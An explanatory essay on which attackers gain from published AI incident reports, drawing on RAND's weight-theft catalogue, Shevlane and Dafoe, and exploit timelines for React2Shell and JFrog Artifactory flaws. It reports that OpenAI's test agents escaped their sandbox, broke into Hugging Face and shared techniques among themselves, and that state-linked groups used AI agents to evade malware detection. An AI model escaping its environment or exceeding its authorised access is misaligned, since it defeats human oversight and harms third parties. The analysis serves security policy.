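# Which Attackers Learn from Published AI Incident Details

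## What can an attacker take from a published AI incident report?

An AI incident is an event in which somebody attacks or misuses an AI system or the systems around it, or in which an AI system itself acts harmfully or without authorisation. The developer, the victim or an outside researcher often publishes an account of what happened and how. Other AI companies and deployers (organisations that run AI systems or build them into their own products) read these accounts to check their own systems for the same weakness. Regulators and journalists read them too, and so can attackers. How much an attacker gains depends on who they are and what the account contains.

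A state actor is a group that works for or takes direction from a government's intelligence or military service. It can pay people to hunt for flaws for months without expecting income from it. Skilled criminals attack for profit, and they can find weaknesses themselves or adapt other people's methods to a new target. A low-skill misuser is someone who could not carry out the attack or misuse without instructions, tools or AI help. These classes describe skill at a particular kind of attack, so one person can belong to two. For example, someone who has broken into company networks for ten years may be a beginner at talking an AI model out of its safety training.

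### What an incident report can contain

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a convenient example because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published long accounts of it. Hugging Face runs a website where people store and share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and it ran them as AI agents, which are models connected to tools so they can carry out a task over many steps. The agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. No human attacker directed them, so the breach belongs to none of the three classes of attacker, but attackers in all three can read the published accounts.

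At the very least, a report reveals that an attack is possible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a short notice of 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. A criminal who doubted that agents could do this would learn that they can, but not how to get the same result. That can affect whether someone attempts an attack, but it makes no difference where everyone already assumes the attack is possible.

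A report may also reveal which target was weak. This information is very useful to an attacker until the owner fixes the flaw, after which it is of little use. Hugging Face had closed the agents' entry routes before it published its report.

The general method stays useful for longer. In the same notice, Hugging Face explained that a malicious dataset had exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, and that the intruder had then collected credentials and moved from one internal system to the next. Any other site that automatically processes files from strangers might have a similar weakness, and a skilled reader now knows where to start looking. The reader can also skip the failed attempts, because the finished account describes the route that worked. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, according to Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *Hugging Face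 drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

Exact instructions or code save an attacker the work of building the attack. Security researchers call such material a proof of concept when it shows that a flaw can be exploited. For example, OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that on 19 July its agents noticed a known vulnerability (a publicly described software flaw) in the operating system of the machine they were running on. They fetched the published exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine.

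Finally, a report may explain how the defenders caught the attacker. It often lists indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a network address or a file's fingerprint, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has targeted them too. That attacker can read the list and learn which traces to change. A description of what raised the alarm is useful to more attackers, since any of them can learn from it which behaviour to avoid.

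### Two accounts of the same breach

Hugging Face followed its first notice with a technical timeline in late July, and OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, in which Hugging Face grouped the agents' actions into about 6,280 clusters over a little more than four days and divided the campaign into two stages: the escape to a launching point on another company's infrastructure, and the intrusion itself. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the timeline a "crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches".

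Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's and judged it notably less technical. Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37 pages were almost all text, with a table of technical events at the end and no code. The difference looks less simple when the details are sorted by kind.

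| Kind of detail | Hugging Face's technical timeline | OpenAI's technical report |
|---|---|---|
| That the attack is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Which target was weak | Hugging Face's dataset-processing software; no name for the product through which the agents left OpenAI's test environment | The same software; also the name of that product, and catalogue numbers for two flaws |
| General method | Both entry routes and the stages after them | The same, with a fuller account of the escape |
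| Exact instructions or code | Lines of code, some with parts left blank | No code, but prose that names file formats and software functions |
| How the defenders detected or traced the agents | Reconstruction from recovered logs | The alerts, their dates, and early signs that staff did not act on |

OpenAI's report contains no code, but a competent intruder could learn the type of each flaw and the order of events from its prose and write the code without much trouble. A novice could not do this. Hugging Face's timeline includes code, but that code is some way from a working tool. In fragments that Willison reproduced, placeholders replace the payload and a network address. The weakness that the code exploited also no longer exists on Hugging Face's servers.

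A report's length is also a poor guide to how much it helps an attacker. Hugging Face's timeline ran to 23 printed pages but referred only to an unspecified "package registry cache proxy", a server that hands out approved software packages. OpenAI's update the same week had seven bullet points, and Forlini noted that this was where OpenAI first named the product, JFrog's Artifactory. The name might be more useful than many pages of forensic detail to an attacker looking for organisations that had not yet installed the fix.

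The accounts differ partly because each company saw a different part of the event. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first notice as the victim's view, to which OpenAI could add whose agents these were, which the victim had no way of knowing. Their accounts of detection differ for the same reason. Hugging Face described how a language model picked out signals in its security data that together pointed to a break-in. OpenAI described several alarms inside its own network. One, on 27 June, followed a scan for open network ports, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. An attacker can learn from this that scanning draws attention but that staff do not always act on it.

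OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, as Forlini pointed out. An attacker who wanted to direct agents at a target would like to see those instructions, and so would another laboratory that wanted to avoid writing similar ones.

### Uplift as a difference

None of this yet amounts to a gain. A burglar who reads how to open a lock that he opens every week has learnt nothing. The gain that matters is uplift: how much more an attacker can do with a piece of information than without it. For a given attacker, a given kind of attack and a given period, say a year, it can take the form of a subtraction:

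uplift = (chance of a successful attack with the report) − (chance of a successful attack without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the report raises an expert's chance of success from 80% to 81%, an uplift of one percentage point, and a novice's from 1% to 6%, an uplift of five points. The novice gains more but would still fail 94% of the time.

An example like this one is easy to misreport, because the novice can accurately be described as "six times as likely to succeed", which sounds alarming, or as "almost certain to fail", which sounds reassuring. The risk of publishing also depends on how many people of each sort will try and how much damage each success does. If 10 experts and 1,000 novices made one attempt each (again, invented numbers), the report would add, on average, 0.1 successful attacks among the experts and 50 among the novices. The increase among the experts might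 still be the greater concern if their successes were ruinous and the novices' were petty.

Nobody can observe both what attackers do after a report is published and what they would have done without it. Investigators can only examine the attacks that happen, and they often confuse three findings: that an attack came after publication, that it resembles what the report described, and that there is evidence the attacker used the report, such as a download record, copied code or a confession. Timing alone is weak evidence, since attacks happen all the time. Resemblance is somewhat better, but two attackers who face the same flaw will often find the same method independently.

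Even proof that attackers used a published detail does not show how large the uplift was. OpenAI's investigators established that the agents of 19 July fetched and adapted a public exploit. But by then OpenAI's agents had already found several zero-days, flaws unknown to the vendor, in Artifactory. They might have taken control of the machine without the published exploit, only more slowly. In that case the exploit saved them time, and the uplift would be large if measured over a day but close to zero over a year.

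### What makes uplift large or small

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. The factors it identifies also apply to incident reports with little change.

On the attackers' side, they begin with counterfactual possession, which is whether an attacker would have had the knowledge anyway. The attacker might discover it independently or learn it from other attackers. The July breach offers a small example of the second route. One agent found that a malicious upload could extract files from Hugging Face's servers, and posted the technique on an improvised message board the agents shared. Within hours hundreds of agents were using it, according to the research organisation METR, which Forlini quotes. Once a method has spread this way, a public report adds little for the attackers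 who share it.

The attacker might also get the same knowledge from another publication. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ignore this possibility when making publication decisions, because every publisher could excuse itself by pointing to the next one. They suggest asking instead which decision one would want the whole field to adopt. That seems right as advice on how to decide, but it does not change how much an attacker gains from a particular report. If a second account was going to appear a week later, the first gave attackers only a week's advantage.

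The next factor is attackers' capacity to absorb and apply what the report contains. This depends on whether they will read and understand it, whether it contains everything they need or only one ingredient among many, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge to offensive use. As an example of the last, Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a model that researchers built to generate fake news articles so that they could study how to detect them. When the researchers used their detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with access to the detector could do the same, and could make similar use of the part of an incident report that explains how the incident was detected.

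Together, the two factors imply that moderately capable attackers gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone": the attacker is capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to have found it alone. In the invented example, a third reader, a moderately skilled criminal, might go from 20 successes in 100 to 45. Who falls in the zone depends on the kind of detail published. A new insight is most useful to highly capable people who had narrowly failed to reach it themselves. Code is most useful to less capable people, since experts could rebuild it from the description. The extreme is what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "script kiddie" case, in which running somebody else's exploit takes hardly any expertise. Published model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, would mainly benefit people who could not afford to train such a model.

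The same two questions apply to defenders, whether they already knew the details and whether they can use them. It also matters whether publication will bring more people to work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how much effort it takes to distribute. Hugging Face could protect everyone who used its servers by repairing them once. JFrog issued a corrected version of Artifactory, but each organisation that runs its own copy, as OpenAI had been doing, has to install it.

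Some weaknesses can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices. Because AI misuse so often exploits social habits like this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The agents in the Hugging Face breach got in through ordinary software flaws, and the same reasoning favours disclosing those once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. Whether publication helps security therefore depends on the kind of AI incident.

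### Hobbs's claim about rogues

According to an old argument from the lock trade, publication gives attackers close to zero uplift. In 1851 the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs caused a scandal in London by picking some of the most trusted English locks. Two years later, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, Hobbs and Dodd answered the "well-meaning persons" who feared that open discussion of weak locks would instruct thieves. Rogues, they wrote, "know already much more than we can teach them". They compared this to exposing watered-down milk, which informed only the customers because the milkmen had always known how to do it.

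According to the book's preface, George Dodd compiled the text, Charles Tomlinson revised it, and Hobbs read the printed sheets and made corrections. Writers usually credit the sentence, which is in the first chapter, to Hobbs alone. He may not have written it, but he left it in when he corrected the sheets.

The argument came up again after the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a paper in 2003 showing how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, and his reply, *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, quoted the 1853 passage. The argument fit his case fairly well. According to Schneier, in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, locksmiths and criminals had both known the technique for over a century, while the customers who bought such locks didn't know the risk.

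But the same case shows the limits of the argument. Although criminals in general knew the technique, some may not have, and a tenant with a grudge and a file was even less likely to know it. Shevlane and Dafoe use Blaze's paper as an example of a disclosure with costly defences, because customers could protect themselves completely only by giving up master keys.

The 1853 text is less confident than the famous line. A few sentences later, Hobbs and Dodd warn that the dishonest are "tolerably certain to be the first to apply the knowledge practically", so they seem to have thought the dishonest had something to learn. They then argue instead that any harm from discussion will be "much more than counterbalanced by good", which can be true even if the uplift is considerable. According to a note in a later printing, a Mr Smyth defended the Bramah lock that Hobbs had picked by pointing out that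 Hobbs had needed sixteen days and that another man had failed to pick a Bramah lock after trying in the evenings for a year. Smyth was not impartial, but if he was right, the ordinary London burglar did not already know how to pick one.

Applied to AI incidents, the strong form of Hobbs's claim is the hypothesis that uplift is close to zero for every class of attacker and every kind of detail. This is most plausible for a state actor reading a general description and least plausible for a low-skill misuser given working code. The hypothesis is false if even one class of attacker can do something with a report that they could not do without it.

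## Do state actors already know what a report reveals?

Of all the people who might read an incident report, a state actor seems the least likely to learn anything from it. The argument is clearest for the theft of model weights. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, so a foreign intelligence service has an obvious reason to want them. In steps, the argument is:

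1. Anyone who steals model weights will use ordinary methods of espionage, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing staff or compromising a supplier.
2. Leading intelligence services already have these methods.
3. So a published account of a theft would teach them little.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that methods are all a state actor could learn from such an account. That premise is weak, though a good deal of evidence supports the two stated ones.

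### RAND's catalogue of attack routes

Much of that evidence is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, where the American research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 ways an attacker could steal a model's weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and AI company security staff, and searched the public record for real attacks of each kind.

The 38 attack routes on the list range from exploiting unpatched software to sending soldiers into a data centre. They also include guessing passwords, bribing employees, using infected USB sticks and exploiting suppliers' access to the target's systems. Only five are specific to AI, such as querying a model enough times to work out its weights from its answers. A security officer at a bank or an arms manufacturer would recognise most of the others.

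According to RAND, attackers had already used the "vast majority" of the routes against real systems. The exceptions were a few advanced methods and several AI-specific routes. Several experts said states had used the advanced methods, although no public evidence existed, and most of the experts who commented thought the AI-specific routes were likely to develop. The precedents mostly involve other targets, such as power plants, hotels and government personnel records. They are good evidence that the methods work on the kinds of computers an AI company uses, but not that a spy has ever used them to steal a leading model.

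To judge which attackers could use each route, RAND ranked them by operational capacity (OC), the skills and resources they could devote to a single operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
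| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders, who have fewer resources but existing access |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

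Attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. The experts scored how feasible each route was for each level, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic protections. Eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for the lowest three levels but feasible for OC4 or OC5. This implies that at least the best criminals could use most of the other routes, and a leading intelligence service can presumably do what criminals can.

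The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about the top two levels than about the bottom three, which is unsurprising since the operations are secret. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Some of what did come out, often decades later, suggests that states had a long head start. Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, became public in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it then. The first unclassified paper on reading secrets from the stray signals of electronic equipment appeared in 1985, some forty years after American officials learned of the problem. The head start on individual software flaws is shorter. A 2017 RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer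 finding a zero-day and an outsider finding the same flaw. Some states also hear of flaws early by law. China, according to RAND, requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the product's maker.

These examples probably make the argument look stronger than it is. When opened files show that a state was decades ahead, the story gets retold, but an agency that first read about a method in a journal has little reason to tell anyone.

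Leading services also lack some of each other's tools. RAND reports that Chinese groups several times obtained NSA exploits years before they became public, and that one of these exploits, for a flaw called EpMe, was in use for at least four years before anyone discovered it. The Chinese group surely knew how to exploit software flaws in general, but it gained a particular flaw and a way to exploit it, which is the kind of detail that publication can also provide.

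Even a leading intelligence service may lack some general methods. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether an attacker could recover a model's weights from its answers, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A published account of a successful attempt would show every intelligence service that it is possible. Because AI companies have only recently begun to develop some defences, methods of defeating them might also be new to any reader. One such defence, which RAND recommends, is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

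RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later extended the framework, applying the same five levels to the theft of techniques and know-how for building AI models. It lists 44 attack routes, most from the earlier catalogue and six new. Its experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tricking staff, because these succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes. When a company loses something in one of these ways, attackers already know the method.

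However, the stolen know-how could be new to state actors. A valuable technique may fit into a few sentences, so a company that explained in detail what an intruder had taken could reveal it to everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineers to use it. A leading state could therefore gain more than a weaker one from such a disclosure.

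### React2Shell

The React2Shell case of December 2025 is harder to reconcile with the claim that state actors already know what publication reveals. React2Shell was a flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. It let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and it had the highest possible severity score. According to CyberInsider, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it privately to Meta on 29 November, and patches were available by 1 December.

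The flaw became public on 3 December. Within hours, Amazon saw two groups with ties to China, Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda, trying to exploit it (The Hacker News, 2025). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also saw scanning and exploitation attempts within hours, some from infrastructure associated with Asian groups, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*.

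These attempts came after publication and targeted the flaw that had just become public. There is also evidence that attackers used published code. Security Affairs, summarising Amazon's findings in *AWS*, wrote that the groups turn public proofs of concept into weapons as soon as these appear online. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, wrote that threat actors were "routinely operationalizing public exploits within hours or days of disclosure" (quoted in Briefly's *AWS*).

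The evidence is weaker for the two named groups. Amazon saw the attempts on honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers, and identified the groups by network addresses and other infrastructure historically linked to Chinese state hacking. Amazon also warned, as quoted by Security Affairs, that several groups use the same anonymising networks at once, which makes it difficult to attribute particular activity to any one of them. An attempt on a decoy also doesn't show that the same group broke into a real server.

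A group that had already found the flaw would also have hurried once it became public, because patching would leave fewer servers to attack. Quick attacks therefore don't prove that the attackers learned of the flaw from its publication. But prior knowledge seems less likely when several groups start within hours of each other, and it would not explain why attackers used public code.

A service with zero-days of its own may still have reason to use a public flaw. RAND points out that whenever attackers use a secret flaw, they risk exposing it and losing it for later operations. A public flaw carries no such risk, and when many other people are attacking it, an attempt is harder to trace to anyone in particular. A service might therefore use React2Shell to try many servers that week without risking its own exploits, even if it could have entered the same servers by other means.

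A notice about a software flaw also differs from most AI incident reports. Many servers were still vulnerable to React2Shell when it became public, whereas a company that reports a break-in has usually fixed the weakness that allowed it. The closest parallel is OpenAI's naming of Artifactory, which other organisations had to patch themselves.

### GTG-10007

State-linked hackers can also use published flaws to find new ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups that used the company's Claude models for attacks. One, which the company calls GTG-10007, was a team of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. They had AI agents search for flaws in security products and network equipment, even while the operators were away.

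The agents used accumulated notes and earlier proofs of concept to hypothesize where a flaw might be. They then wrote exploits and tested them on the group's own copies of the products. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Anthropic describes the lookups directly, so we don't have to infer them from timing or resemblance. It is much harder to tell how much they helped. Code that exploits an old flaw can suggest where to look for a similar one, but the agents were also examining the products' software and might have found the same flaws anyway.

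It is also unclear whether GTG-10007 was a state actor. Anthropic calls the campaign espionage and reports that the group collected material in line with state intelligence priorities, including foreign military doctrine. But two operators were undergraduates, one operator was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, and the group focused its hands-on intrusions on victims in China. The operators may have been contractors, or students hoping to become contractors. If so, the case is better evidence about the people a state can recruit than about a leading intelligence service.

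### Knowing a method and knowing a target

An intelligence service that knew every method would still have to decide where to use each one. RAND distinguishes flaws in software that almost everyone runs from flaws that an attacker looks for with one target in mind. To find the second kind, the attacker must first learn what the target uses. An incident report may help by revealing which laboratory was weak, which supplier it relied on and what its monitoring missed.

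Some of RAND's precedents show how useful a supplier's name can be. Intruders reached the customer data of Target, an American retailer, through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. The attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly attacked five vendors before getting it into the plant. Anyone planning a similar operation against an AI laboratory would want to know who its suppliers are. The laboratory may have patched its own systems by the time it publishes a report, but it will often still have the same supplier.

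Details about monitoring are useful in a similar way. An outsider would have had difficulty learning, for example, that OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the alarm in June. In a theft of weights, the service might most want to know how much data had left before anybody noticed. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, and RAND treats their size as an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to detect. A report that revealed how much copying went unnoticed would reduce that advantage.

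Such details go out of date when the laboratory changes its systems. But state actors can wait, since RAND's highest level covers operations that last for years. An organisation's habits also often change more slowly than its software.

Moderately capable attackers may well gain the most from a method, as in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, but a fact about a target is most useful to whoever has the most ways to exploit it. If a report reveals that a laboratory depends on a small maintenance company, a novice can do almost nothing with that, whereas a large intelligence service could hack the company, bribe an employee or place an agent on its staff.

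A large service also has other ways to learn such facts. The participants whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human intelligence the most important threat, including employees who give away sensitive information in casual conversation or at conferences. A service with a source inside the laboratory may gain nothing from the report, while one without a source could save months of work. The strength of the original argument therefore depends on how well a service already knows the company, as well as on how skilled it is.

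### What a group learns from a report about itself

A state group may also read a report about its own operations. It can learn that it was detected, which tools and addresses to abandon, and perhaps how the investigators identified it. It can also learn from omissions. If the group broke into thirty organisations and the report describes twenty, it has some reason to hope that the other ten break-ins are still undetected, although the investigators might have left them out on purpose.

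Anthropic describes a group, GTG-20006, whose activities it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. This assessment matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in governments and drone manufacturers.

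The group's AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents kept modifying and rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. The human operators mostly intervened to adjust the agents' instructions.

The agents rebuilt the malware because a security product detected it, and they would have done the same if nobody had published anything. The case is therefore not evidence that state groups read reports about themselves and change their tools in response.

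The case does suggest that some published details are of little use to such a group. If the group can test its malware against security products, it learns little from a list of file fingerprints that it could not discover the same day. The list may also become useless to defenders sooner, since the group can replace the files quickly. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, evade new detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

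No such test would have told the group everything in Anthropic's report, which gave one operator's alias, named several of the group's tools and described the kinds of organisation that Anthropic knew the group had targeted. Anthropic had also disrupted the group's activity, which probably alerted the operators before the report came out. If so, the report would still have given them a better idea of how much Anthropic knew.

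Testing whether publication itself changes a group's behaviour requires a case in which publication and detection happened at different times. GTG-20006 might provide one. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods, infecting hotel guests' devices through the hotel's Wi-Fi. If security products had already been detecting the malware for some time, and the group abandoned the method only after July, that would be fairly good evidence that it was responding to publication. Anthropic mentions Microsoft's report but does not connect it with any change in the group's tools.

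### Weaker states

The claim that state actors already know what a report reveals applies mainly to a few leading intelligence services. RAND reserves its highest level of attacker capability for a handful of operations by the most capable states. It places many of the world's intelligence agencies one level lower, and some governments are presumably less capable than that.

A report can give knowledge to a weaker state, but not the staff, money or access to communication networks that the largest operations require. A government with ten competent hackers could not repeat an operation that took a thousand people several years, however well it was described. It could gain more from a method that a small team can copy, and probably most from working code for a flaw that its targets have not yet patched. In this respect it is more like the moderately skilled criminal in the Goldilocks zone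 than a leading service.

A state that cannot find flaws itself may be able to buy them. RAND puts the price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. It also says that for years, clients of the spyware company NSO Group could run malware on any iPhone in the world without the owner's knowledge. For a state with this kind of access, a free published exploit mainly saves money. It helps a state more if that state lacks the skill to find exploits and no seller will deal with it.

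Even a small uplift of this kind could matter to the victims. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the low cost of entry may allow a smaller and less advanced nation to threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one. The weaker state only has to find one organisation there that has not installed the patch, even if its own intelligence service is far less capable than the stronger state's.

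This reasoning is becoming harder to check against real attacks. Anthropic reports that the method it documented in a suspected state campaign in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. If a skilful attack follows soon after a report, investigators may therefore be unable to tell whether a leading intelligence service, a weaker state or a criminal group carried it out.

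## What do skilled criminals learn?

For software flaws, skilled criminals come closest to Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. They can use a flaw once somebody else has described it, but they seldom pay to discover one, mainly because it is a bad investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a new flaw in a server product costs $200,000 and a gang expects to extort $150,000 with it before the vendor issues a fix. The gang won't do the research. If someone else publishes the flaw and building an attack from the description costs $5,000, the gang profits even if most customers patch quickly and its income falls to $50,000. An intelligence service that wants one laboratory's model weights might spend the $200,000 to find the flaw itself.

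Extortionists also care less than spies about whom they attack. A flaw that remains unpatched on 2% of servers is probably useless to a spy with one target, but a gang that tries 50,000 servers will find about a thousand vulnerable ones.

But without the published flaw, the gang might have made money another way, such as by breaking into different companies with stolen passwords. Publication can therefore greatly increase attacks through one flaw while adding much less to total crime.

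### Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to leak it unless they pay. In September 2026 Anthropic described several groups of operators it suspected of being affiliates. One attacker among them appeared to scrape submissions to HackerOne and other bug-bounty programmes, through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The attacker did this as reconnaissance during attacks on particular companies.

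Companies often let researchers publish such submissions after the fix. The flaw is no use by then, but the text may reveal the names of internal systems or the sort of mistake the company's developers tend to make. A criminal would read it for facts about a target, much as an intelligence service might. In this case at least one criminal probably looked for such material, but Anthropic does not say what the attacker found in the submissions or whether any break-in depended on them.

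The same attacker claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it also broke into and extorted. If that is true, it could find some flaws by itself. Payments of that size suggest the flaws were fairly modest, although bounties generally pay less than zero-day buyers do.

Anthropic also describes opportunists who race to exploit newly patched flaws before customers install the patch. The patch helps them because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed. Anthropic does not say how many victims these opportunists reached this way. Most of the suspected affiliates' intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys. One French-speaking operator needed no published account of an attack to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that developers had left inside.

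### The July flaws in Artifactory

JFrog's Artifactory, the product through which OpenAI's agents escaped in July, is a better place to look for the effects of publication. Companies build software from the packages it holds. An intruder who controls it can steal credentials or tamper with programs before they reach customers, so criminals had good reason to break in. Within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, criminals were breaking into other organisations' copies of Artifactory.

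JFrog has not said when OpenAI first reported the flaws privately, but other dates narrow it down. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), an account of a talk by two OpenAI staff, reports that the agents took over OpenAI's copy of Artifactory between 4 and 6 July, and that OpenAI then worked with JFrog on a fix. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) states that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. If that event was the takeover, JFrog received the first report between about 4 and 8 July. The agents then exploited another zero-day, which OpenAI must have reported later.

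JFrog publicly confirmed on 27 July that the agents had exploited Artifactory and said it had released fixes. OpenAI first named the product a day later, according to Fortune (2026). Attackers could therefore learn the name about three weeks after the first private report.

Several Artifactory flaws also received public entries on 27 July in the CVE catalogue, the standard numbered list of software flaws. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that neither company had said which entries, if any, matched the flaws the agents used. This makes it harder to tell whether outsiders later exploited those flaws.

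Outsiders exploited one of the July entries, CVE-2026-42016. The security company Wiz saw attackers combine it with another flaw, CVE-2026-42018, between 15 August and 8 September, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026). One flaw gave them a digital pass with few privileges, and the other let them exchange it for an administrator's. In some cases they created an administrator account within five minutes of their first request. Wiz did not think a single group was responsible for everything it saw.

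OpenAI's agents probably did not use CVE-2026-42016 to escape. The catalogue entry, CVE Program's *Incorrect authorization validation of user token in JFrog Artifactory allows Privilege Escalation* (2026), credits an OpenAI researcher with finding the flaw, but JFrog reserved its CVE number on 23 April, more than two months before the takeover. The flaws the agents used were new to JFrog in July.

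CVE-2026-42018 was also known before the incident. NetSPI, a security testing company, reported it privately to JFrog in April and later published a full technical account. JFrog fixed it in one line of versions on 28 April and in an older line on 12 August. The flaw became public on 12 August, according to *CVE-2026-42018* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and the attacks that Wiz saw began three days later. In the fifteen weeks between the two fixes, anyone could have compared the fixed April version with the one before it and perhaps found the flaw. The timing suggests that most criminals waited until somebody pointed it out, although Wiz may have missed earlier attacks.

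The flaw with the clearest link to the incident is CVE-2026-66384, which The Stack identifies as the one the agents escaped through. On 27 August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but the listing is not good evidence that criminals had used it. It came a day after OpenAI published its technical report, and CISA may have been counting the agents as the attackers. SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the same batch included a Linux flaw that AI agents had reportedly exploited inside OpenAI. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384*, an entry in a database of flaws, also shows CISA's separate assessment of exploitation as "none".

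| Flaw | Public since | Did OpenAI's agents use it? | Did outsiders use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42016 | 27 July | Probably not | Yes, combined with CVE-2026-42018 |
| CVE-2026-42018 | 12 August | No evidence | Yes, combined with CVE-2026-42016 |
| CVE-2026-66384 | 12 August | Yes, according to The Stack | No good evidence |
| CVE-2026-82329 | 28 August | No evidence | Yes, reported on 1 September |

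### Six days of attacks on CVE-2026-82329

The last flaw in the table was the most dangerous to other organisations. Anyone who could reach an unpatched server with default settings could become its administrator, without needing a password or a second flaw. JFrog disclosed and patched it on 28 August, with a one-sentence public description that gave no method.

Fastly's *CVE-2026-82329* reports no attempts to exploit the flaw in traffic to the websites Fastly serves on the day of disclosure, and only a handful over the next two days. On 31 August there were about 75,000, but nearly 98% of them came from security companies and researchers. Someone published a working exploit on 1 September, and Fastly counted about 171,000 attempts that day and about 406,000 the next. Few of the attempts on 1 September came from researchers, so attempts by everyone else rose from roughly 2,000 on 31 August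 to roughly 170,000 on 1 September.

Some attackers may not have needed the published code. Kovacs (2026), in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*, reported exploitation on the morning of 1 September, but Fastly saw mass scanning begin only that afternoon. The security company watchTowr had caught the early attackers on its honeypots. Techzine's *Software targeted in Hugging Face attack exploited again* reported that they used a few network addresses and that watchTowr had not yet seen large-scale scanning. They may have worked out the flaw from the patch, unless the exploit was already public when they began.

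*JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its list on 2 September. A US federal agency that waited for this listing would have started patching after the mass scanning began.

In this case, there is evidence that attackers used the published exploit, in addition to the timing of the attacks. A program that contacts a server usually sends a label identifying itself, and the published exploit came with a default label. Fastly found that label on requests from several attackers who were choosing their targets. An attacker could have written a different program and copied the label, but had no obvious reason to. The mass scanners, who accounted for most of the traffic, sent a different label, so this evidence doesn't apply to them.

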